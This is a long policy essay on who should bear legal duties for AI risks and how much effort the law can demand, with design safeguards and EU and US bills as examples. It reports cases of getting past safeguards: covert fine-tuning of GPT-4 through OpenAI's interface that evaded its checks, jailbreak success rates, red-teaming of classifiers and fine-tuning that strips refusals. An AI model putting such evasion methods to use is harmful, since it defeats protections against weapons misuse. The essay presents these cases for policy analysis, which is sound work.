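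The main objection to making modifiers responsible is that there are so many of them. Regulation costs small firms proportionately more, so some might give up and leave the market to the largest companies, while others might ignore the law because they don't expect anyone to enforce it. Modifiers may also be unable to find the dangers they create, particularly if they can access the model only through someone else's servers. These are strong reasons not to require full safety evaluations from everyone, but they matter much less for a short test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, which a ten-person start-up could manage if the developer supplied the questions.

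Placing duties on original developers avoids this multiplication. A developer could screen customers who want to fine-tune its model, monitor or restrict what they do, and leave a safety margin in its own tests for abilities that modifiers might add. Many developers already do some of this.

However, a regulator with power only over the original developer couldn't stop a modifier that had made a model dangerous. A developer could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to train the model on data that the parent company isn't allowed to use. Developers might also forbid useful modifications or keep customers' data for longer than they should. Their controls can also fail, as in an experiment cited by Williams and colleagues. Researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to act on harmful instructions, evading the company's checks on training data and on the model's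 answers. Most of these controls are impractical for models with open weights.

Relying on guidance and tort law is the cheapest option. Guidance lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, and it may influence what a court regards as reasonable care. Tort law can deal with dangers that nobody thought to list. It may also suit modifiers better than original developers, since a firm that adapts a model for hospitals can easily foresee that a wrong dose might hurt a patient. But many small modifiers would not follow voluntary guidance, and victims would struggle to prove which company's training caused the harm.

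Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including foreseeable modifications in any law on original developers. Governments would meanwhile watch for harm from modified models, and regulate some modifiers directly if the other measures weren't enough. The rule Williams and colleagues sketch for this would apply only if the original model was already regulated. It would cover modifiers that had knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or had other reasons to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. A covered modifier would have to register, and show either that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase.

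This rule is better than the Commission's criterion because it covers someone who cheaply and deliberately removes a model's refusals. But it might miss a start-up that accidentally weakens the refusals while training on harmless clinical records, since the start-up might have no reason to suspect a problem. Requiring the standard before-and-after test would close most of this gap. The rule would also miss someone who fine-tunes a small, unregulated model on pathogen data, even though Williams and colleagues accept that a modifier could in theory make a less advanced model unacceptably dangerous.

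In the wrong-dose case, special rules for modifiers add fairly little, because regulators can hold the start-up responsible as the product's supplier. The rules matter more for biological weapons, but mainly when the modifier is a company or a person who publishes modified models openly. An attacker who modifies an open-weight model in private will not register, so protection against that attacker still depends on what the original developer did before release.

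### Medicines, aircraft and explosives

Other industries have dealt with modified products for decades. In the EU and Britain, a company can make a minor change to an approved medicine, such as a small adjustment to the manufacturing process, by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that makes a generic medicine must show that its product is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly have to show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

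The comparison with generic drugs is a little strained because a modifier usually wants its model to behave differently from the original. Equivalence would therefore have to apply to the model's safeguards rather than its answers. The distinction between minor and major changes is easier to apply to models, provided the regulator can specify which fine-tunes are major.

Aviation may be the most useful comparison. Anyone who wants to make a major modification to a certified aircraft, such as fitting new wingtips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. The applicant has to test how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just whether the new part works. A sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new certificate altogether. Aviation authorities judge a change by its effect on weight, balance, strength and reliability, however little work it took to design. The Commission's compute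 criterion comes close to excusing a dangerous change because it took little work. But aviation authorities start from an aircraft they have already certified, and no regulator has certified a foundation model in this way, so a modifier would have no approved baseline to measure against.

Chemical and food laws place some duties on suppliers. Under EU law, a company that sells certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. American makers of food additives have to tell food producers how to use them safely. EU food companies must be able to identify who supplied a product and which businesses they sold it to, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A model developer could similarly check who wants to fine-tune its model, publish the limits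 of its testing, and keep records of modified versions.

These duties would work well for a closed model, since every customer who fine-tunes it has an account with the developer or a cloud company. They work badly for open weights because one download is enough to make any number of copies, whereas a buyer of ammonium nitrate has to go back to a supplier for each new batch. Record-keeping could still help a regulator find out which published models share a fault.

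## What a developer can fix during design

The value of a duty on developers depends on how much danger they can remove before release. A developer can choose the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, give users access in stages, or keep the model in-house. Researchers and companies have measured how well some of these steps work.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes measures that act on the product itself as the first and most important step in risk management generally. For a language model, these measures start with what it learns.

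### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned how to grow a dangerous pathogen can't explain it to a user, however the user asks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data, and removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons before training the others.

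Their full filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. In the data for the last phase of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, but the model classified nearly half of those as harmless, so the full filter removed 5.0%.

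The researchers tested the models with questions about related but harmless biology instead of real weapons instructions. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

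The effect of filtering also lasted through later training, which can weaken a model's safeguards. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model for comparison. This is encouraging for the hospital-notes start-up, which might otherwise weaken the safeguards by accident, but clinical records are closer to the missing subject than Wikipedia articles are.

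Filtering also took little compute. The second stage used 0.83% as much as training did. The compute this filter needs depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained, so it would add only about 0.014% to the training compute of the earlier 400-billion-parameter example model. A developer would probably want a better filter, and would have enough compute to run one.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. They point out that an attacker who can find such a passage could simply read it. That is a fair reply for small models but a weaker one for a model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice and plan the next step. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes dangerous subjects made the filtered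 models much less able to use the passages. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information.

The results may also not carry over to frontier models. The tested models each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/1,600 of the example model's compute and below even the EU's lowest threshold. A much more capable model might work out from ordinary biology what the filter had removed.

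In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found the opposite trend among small models, with filtering becoming more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous abilities. When they filtered out individual words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Still, the example model is more than 200 times larger than the largest one they tested.

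This experiment also shows how filtering would affect the hospital product. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and their answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct, while their biology scores held up. A developer can remove pathogen knowledge without ruining a note-writing product, but removing medical knowledge would ruin it.

Filtering doesn't suit every kind of fault either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and warns that filters make errors and can lower the quality of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is between knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Dropping a decimal point is more like a tendency, since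 a developer couldn't prevent it by deleting a particular set of documents.

Researchers are looking for alternatives that depend less on perfect filters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the model so that the developer can remove it. The experiments used models of at most 254 million parameters and harmless subjects such as Spanish, so the method is a long way from supporting a legal duty.

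### Removing hacking skills from Kimi

In 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the model's weights in November, it took cyberattack material out of both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

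Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

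The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the increase. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than K3, even though Moonshot made a real effort to prevent this.

One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the data from the beginning. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and a model this good at finding bugs will find some that an attacker can use.

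Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is narrower than making the model safe. Measured against DeepSeek's open model, the cuts succeeded, because they lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it. But this standard is relative, so it has the same defect as a threshold based on distance from the frontier. Even if every developer stays just behind the frontier, the models they publish can still become steadily more dangerous.

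### Safety training and filters around the model

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the protection fails when someone gets around the refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that techniques designed to do this ("jailbreaks") succeeded in 86% of attempts against a Claude model without additional filters.

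That figure covers determined attempts, but safety training is still useful against someone who just asks. Some developers don't provide even that much protection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting when the British and American government institutes tested it. A legal duty to train models to refuse would therefore change what some companies do.

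Developers can also combine safety training with filtered data. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

The developer of a hosted model can add filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic found that the first version of its filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but also increased computing costs by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

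*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses less computing power. A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a more powerful filter then reads the request and answer together in the suspicious ones. The company's testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to make a protected model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning a technique that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found no technique that worked on all eight.

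The new filter adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. At that rate, a product that writes ten million hospital notes a year would mistakenly refuse about 5,000 of them, compared with 38,000 under the old system. The start-up could handle 5,000 by asking a doctor to write those notes by hand.

These are the best results for any safeguard discussed here, but they depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the company's bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find ways to defeat an intermediate version completely. A well-funded group might do the same to the current version.

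A filter of this kind can't catch a wrong dose, even one ten times too high, without the recording or the patient's weight to compare it with. The start-up has that information, so its own dose check is the equivalent safeguard for this risk.

### Staged access and the decision not to release

A developer can also give a model to a small group first and widen access as it finds and fixes problems. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists phased access among the EU code's safety measures, along with data filtering and refusal training. Moonshot's release had a brief stage like this, whether or not safety was the reason. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had up to 12 days when it could still have corrected the model or withheld the weights. Promising a date makes it harder to act on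 problems found before then, so a law that required staged access should also require the developer to decide at each stage whether to continue.

Stages can depend on the user as well as the date. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could filter out dangerous biology and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. A vaccine researcher would then get help that an anonymous customer would not. This approach takes advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies.

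Not releasing a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, as long as nobody steals it. But it doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. It also deprives everyone of the model's benefits, so a developer would normally consider offering a hosted version first.

Keeping only the weights private still has drawbacks. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. Open weights also allow independent research and let a hospital, for example, run a model without sending patients' records to another company.

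Withholding a model gives little protection if an equally dangerous open model is already available. If no such model is available yet, withholding one may only delay the danger. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. But even a year's delay would be valuable if governments used it to introduce screening of DNA orders.

### What changes when the weights are public

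The form of release determines which of these safeguards the developer can maintain:

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains effective | Remains effective against a fair amount of later training |
| Safety training | Developer can strengthen it after release | Later training can weaken it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer applies them to everyone | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
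| Correction of a fault | Reaches every customer | Reaches only people who download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Developer can end access | Existing copies keep working |

The European Commission's power to recall a model is much weaker when the model's weights are open, because a recall could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

Despite this, EU law exempts the developers of many open models from Article 53's documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information about usage already makes a model fairly transparent. The duties on copyright and training data remain, because the weights reveal little about either.

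The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences that require large companies to buy separate permission. The developer may check users' identities and forbid particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

The argument about transparency is only partly convincing. A start-up that knows a model has 400 billion parameters still can't tell whether it drops decimal points. The guidelines require the public information to cover the model's limitations, which should help, but the exemption also removes the duty to record test results for regulators.

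The European Commission's *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, explains that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk because transparency and an open licence aren't sufficient reasons to excuse them from the rules. This makes sense because the exemption is for duties to provide information, and publishing a model already provides some of that information. Publishing it doesn't fulfil a duty to reduce the risk of a biological attack, and it takes away some of the developer's means of reducing that risk.

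A developer can't escape these duties by citing its safeguards either. Under the guidelines, filtering and refusal training count towards the duty to mitigate systemic risk, but they don't show that the model falls outside the category. This is a good rule, especially for open-weight models, because other people may later undo some of their safeguards.

### Lighter duties or earlier ones

Developers of open models can argue that the law shouldn't hold them responsible for copies they can't control. If duties should follow control, responsibility for a copy should pass to whoever runs it. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that the risk of an open model depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders. A duty to prevent all harm from every copy would amount to a ban on publishing capable models, and the public would lose the benefits of openness.

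A developer that publishes a model's weights had control over the model and knowingly gave it up. If losing control reduced a developer's duties overall, a company with a dangerous model could lighten its legal burden by publishing the weights, the most dangerous thing it could do with them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the AI Act's preamble states that early notice to the AI Office is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release.

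Both arguments are right, but about different duties. It would be pointless to require a developer to monitor copies of a model on other people's computers, so duties like that should end when the model is published. The duties that apply before publication should become stricter to compensate. If a model might help with biological weapons, the developer should filter the data from the start of training, test how dangerous the model becomes if someone weakens its refusals, and consider the results when deciding whether to publish. This is a more reasonable demand than it would have been a few years ago, because there is now evidence that filtering remains fairly effective after publication and costs little.

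Stricter duties before publication would still discourage some open releases. That seems acceptable when the danger is a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for ordinary faults. In the wrong-dose case, open weights give the start-up more control, because it can retrain the model itself and the developer can't suddenly change the model and invalidate the start-up's tests. But the start-up also has to install any corrections itself.

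### Which risks design can fix

Developers can substantially reduce a danger during design when the danger depends on specialised knowledge that harmless products rarely need. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is the best example, although the direct evidence comes from small models.

Developers can also reduce a model's general tendency to make mistakes. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Suppose dose errors fell in the same proportion, from one in every 1,000 notes. A product that writes ten million notes a year would then make about 3,500 errors instead of 10,000. Only the developer could deliver this large improvement to every product at once, but no hospital would accept 3,500 wrong doses without another check.

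The remaining dose errors can be fixed only in use. Some come from a noisy recording, a doctor who misspeaks or a drug with an unusual range of doses, and a developer can't remove these causes by changing the model. If the start-up's automatic check caught 99% of the errors, about 35 would be left, and a pharmacist could catch some of those. Even a perfectly accurate model would need these checks, because it would write down a wrong dose if the doctor said one.

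The biological weapon example also includes risks that nobody can yet fix, in design or in use. No developer can guarantee that a capable hosted model will resist every jailbreak. With open weights, an attacker can combine further training with information from elsewhere, and the defences in *Deep Ignorance* did not withstand that combination. A model's general ability to reason, plan and explain helps an attacker for the same reasons it helps a student, so a developer can't remove it without making the model much less useful to everyone. Hacking poses the same problem more immediately, as Moonshot's result suggests.

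If a danger remains after all this work, what the law should require depends on the standard of effort it sets. The developer of a hosted model can keep improving its filters and banning abusive users. The developer of an open model has to decide before publication whether the remaining danger is acceptable, because afterwards the main protection against an attacker will come from laboratories and companies that sell DNA, which are outside the AI stack.

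## How much effort the law can demand

A law that makes a developer responsible for a danger also has to specify how hard the developer must try to reduce it. The main standards that courts and regulators have developed in other industries are, roughly from least to most strict, disclosure only, reasonable care, reasonable practicability, state of the art, and a fixed limit on risk.

### From disclosure to a fixed limit

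Under a disclosure standard, a developer has to publish what it does about a risk, but it can choose to do very little. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois come closest to this standard. The American Enterprise Institute describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Disclosure has more force if the law also penalises a developer for breaking its published promises, as California's does. But that gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

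Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board to look after it. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If the precaution only lowers the probability, from P₀ to P₁, the right-hand side becomes (P₀ − P₁) × L, which is the expected harm that the precaution prevents. Courts rarely have such precise figures, so they also look at what other companies do. But following common practice is not a defence in itself. In 1932 Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies didn't supply radios. An AI developer couldn't defend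 itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

British workplace law uses a stricter standard, reasonable practicability. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when an unsupported part of a roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if the employer proved that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The court gave no figure for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, safety officials suggested factors from about two to ten, with higher factors for greater risks to the public.

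A state-of-the-art standard requires the best safety practice technically available at the time. It becomes stricter as technology improves, without any change to the law. But it can demand an expensive safeguard against a trivial risk, and it demands little in a new field where even the best practice is poor. Companies will also argue about what counts as available. For example, a developer could say that nobody has yet shown that filtering training data works well on a large model.

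A fixed limit sets the highest risk the law allows, however much reducing it would cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a given member of the public as about the most risk an industrial activity may impose. It still expects companies below that limit to do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce risk further, so a regulator can combine these standards.

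### One risk under each standard

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut the risk by 80%, to 1 in 5,000, reducing the expected harm by $8 million a year.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Has the company published what it does about the risk? | It can release the model without the safeguard |
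| Reasonable care | Does the safeguard cost less than $8 million? | It can release the model without the safeguard |
| Reasonable practicability, at a factor of three | Does the safeguard cost less than $24 million? | It must add the safeguard |
| State of the art | Is this the best safeguard available? | If so, it must add the safeguard at any price |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 a year | Is the remaining risk below the limit? | It can't release the model even with the safeguard |

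The results depend heavily on the probability, which nobody knows. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that the real risk is 1 in 100 a year, and otherwise accepts the company's estimate. The average risk is then 2.8 in 1,000, the safeguard saves $22.4 million a year, and Hand's test now requires it. A developer that uses only its most likely estimate and ignores worse possibilities will do too little even by the standard of reasonable care.

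The results also depend on which other safeguards are available. If a simpler safeguard would halve the risk for $2 million a year, it would save $5 million, and reasonable care would require it. Moving from that safeguard to the better one would cost $18 million more and save only $3 million more. Because the extra cost is six times the extra benefit, the law would no longer require the better safeguard under a factor of three. A regulator needs to see all the developer's options, because the developer could otherwise present only the comparison that suits it.

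The fixed limit looks wasteful in this example. With the $20 million safeguard in place, banning the model would prevent only $2 million a year in expected harm, far less than the ban would give up if the model is worth $500 million a year to its users. The case for the limit is that expected cost may greatly understate how bad a catastrophe would be, because people can't undo it and it may overwhelm the institutions that would normally help. If ten companies each ran an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 10%, compared with about 1% if each ran a risk of 1 in 10,000.

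Checking compliance with such a limit is very hard. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights, but a few years without a biological attack would be almost no evidence of whether the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. In practice a regulator would have to replace the probability with a capability threshold, and good tests for that are difficult to design.

### Whether anyone should owe what they can't do

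Developers can object that some of these standards demand the impossible. No known safeguard stops every determined attacker, so a law that required one would punish developers for failing to do what nobody can do. The objection rests on a principle that philosophers express as "ought implies can" and lawyers as an old maxim that the law doesn't compel the impossible. Reasonable care, reasonable practicability and state of the art are all roughly consistent with this principle, but a fixed limit isn't, because it applies whether or not developers can meet it.

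The obvious answer is that a developer can decline to release the model. A company that can't make a drug safe enough has no right to sell it anyway, and nobody thinks this requires the impossible. A rule against releasing a model above a certain level of danger works the same way, because every developer can comply by keeping the model in-house. (It would still have to contain the model, as OpenAI's tests showed.)

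This answer fails once a developer has published the weights, but the law doesn't usually excuse people who made their own compliance impossible. The law also distinguishes what nobody can do from what a particular company can't do. An English court held in 1971 that a learner driver owes the same care as a competent one. By the same reasoning, the biology start-up with 40 employees couldn't plead inexperience if its model helped someone make a virus more contagious.

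Strict rules can also make companies develop technology they say is impossible. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers protested that they didn't have the technology. By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from the exhaust. An AI developer might similarly find a better safeguard if it couldn't sell its next model without one.

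The history of the car rules also supports the developers' side. Regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. The carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits took full effect only in the early 1980s. If no car had met the rules in 1975, the government would hardly have closed the whole industry. The threat worked because carmakers had a promising technique, regulators could measure exhaust gases precisely, and people could keep driving in the meantime.

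Rules that are too strict may go unenforced. Since 1958 American law has banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after studies linked it to cancer in rats, Congress stopped it. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism by which saccharin caused cancer in rats didn't apply to humans. An AI law that banned every model with any risk of misuse would probably go unenforced too, and if officials did enforce it, it would stop useful work in medicine and science.

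Because nobody should be required to do the impossible, there is good reason not to demand a perfect safeguard. But that principle is a weak argument for letting a developer release a model regardless of the danger that remains. Where researchers have a promising method for building a stronger safeguard, a regulator could set a deadline for it and allow extensions if real efforts fail. Where nobody has a promising method, it makes more sense to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. For hospital notes, a rule against any wrong dose would be unreasonable, because doctors who type their own notes also make mistakes. A regulator might instead use those doctors' error rate as a starting point for setting a maximum.

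### Europe's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels for each systemic risk in advance, decide which levels they will accept, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They can go ahead with a model only if they find all the risks acceptable.

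This process resembles a fixed limit, except that each developer sets its own. A limit of 1 in 500 would let the company in the example release the model without the $20 million safeguard, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 would prevent it from releasing the model at all. The Code's levels mostly describe what a model can do rather than yearly probabilities, but the effect is similar. Setting the limit in advance at least makes it harder for a company to loosen it when a launch is near and a test has gone badly.

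The Code is stricter about how developers measure risk. Their evaluations must be state of the art, and they must generally bring in independent evaluators. A developer can skip this outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. This strictness is a little odd, since developers can largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can still challenge their decisions, because Article 55 is binding whatever a company's own framework allows.

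The Code also covers how a company organises its work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment that requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can check these requirements about effort, and they might have helped OpenAI act on its warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can meet them all and still release a dangerous model, so they can't replace a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

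### S.B. 1047 and its veto

California's S.B. 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; crimes of similar severity committed by a model acting on its own; and comparable harms.

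The bill also set out some of what reasonable care meant in practice. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the risks before release, submit a statement of compliance, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and protect whistleblowers. A court judging the developer's care could have considered how well it followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of other developers. This is more useful than a bare instruction to be reasonable, because a developer can see in advance much of what a court will examine.

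An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause critical harm. Legislators weakened this to "reasonable care" in August 2024, after companies objected. Critics said that even the new wording required too much confidence that nobody could misuse a model. Supporters replied that reasonable care had never meant certainty and that negligence law already required it of AI developers. They were right about the term's meaning. But if the duty already existed, the dispute over wording got more attention than it deserved, because the bill's main changes were the advance planning, the audits and the state's power to enforce them.

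Separately from the duty to take care, the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the worked example, Hand's test doesn't require the company to buy the $20 million safeguard, so the company can take every reasonable precaution and still leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. The bill set no threshold for unreasonable risk, so a court would have to decide whether that risk was unreasonable in itself, presumably by weighing it against the model's benefits.

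Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to which models the bill covered, so the veto doesn't show that reasonable care is too strict a standard for AI developers. The bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and Newsom warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His point about small models is a good one, as the biology start-up shows, but the one about settings has little force for biological weapons.

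### The release ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

In its place, a large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes in detail how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had first approved. People harmed by a violation can't use the act to sue.

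The company in the worked example could release the model and still comply with the amended act, as long as it published its estimate of 1 in 1,000 and explained that it considers the $20 million safeguard too expensive. Under the original bill, the state could have asked a court to find that risk unreasonable. The amended version is easier to follow, because a developer can check whether it has published a document much more easily than it can predict whether a judge will find a risk unreasonable. But it leaves New York without a rule against releasing a model that the developer considers dangerous.

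### A duty of care in the US Senate

In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

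Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described the duty as taking reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking them, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as reasonable. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published the bill's text.

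The two descriptions could lead to quite different laws. A company might claim to have designed a model "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe even if it tried only cheap safeguards, whereas under a duty to take reasonable precautions, a court could ask which precautions the company left out. The power to demand proof may matter more than either wording. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Here the developer, which has most of the evidence, would have to show that it was careful, as the employer had to in *Edwards*.

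ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. They were right that a duty of care leaves much undecided. If the law requires only "reasonable" care, each developer first decides for itself what that means, and a court may not correct it until after a disaster. But detailed government standards can quickly go out of date. A general duty with minimum safeguards that an agency can revise would reduce both problems.

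The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of another Senate bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn, describes a similar approach, in which developers would have a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users and the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum reasonable safeguards. But the victims of a biological attack probably wouldn't be users of the model. For catastrophic risks the bill relies mainly on protocols, reports and a federal testing programme that developers would have to comply with before deployment.

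The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Even an agreed bill would have been hard to enact, because President Trump had said that existing powers were already adequate.

Newer proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers could release advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. That bill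 would make models meet government standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as release, so the bill would cover models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

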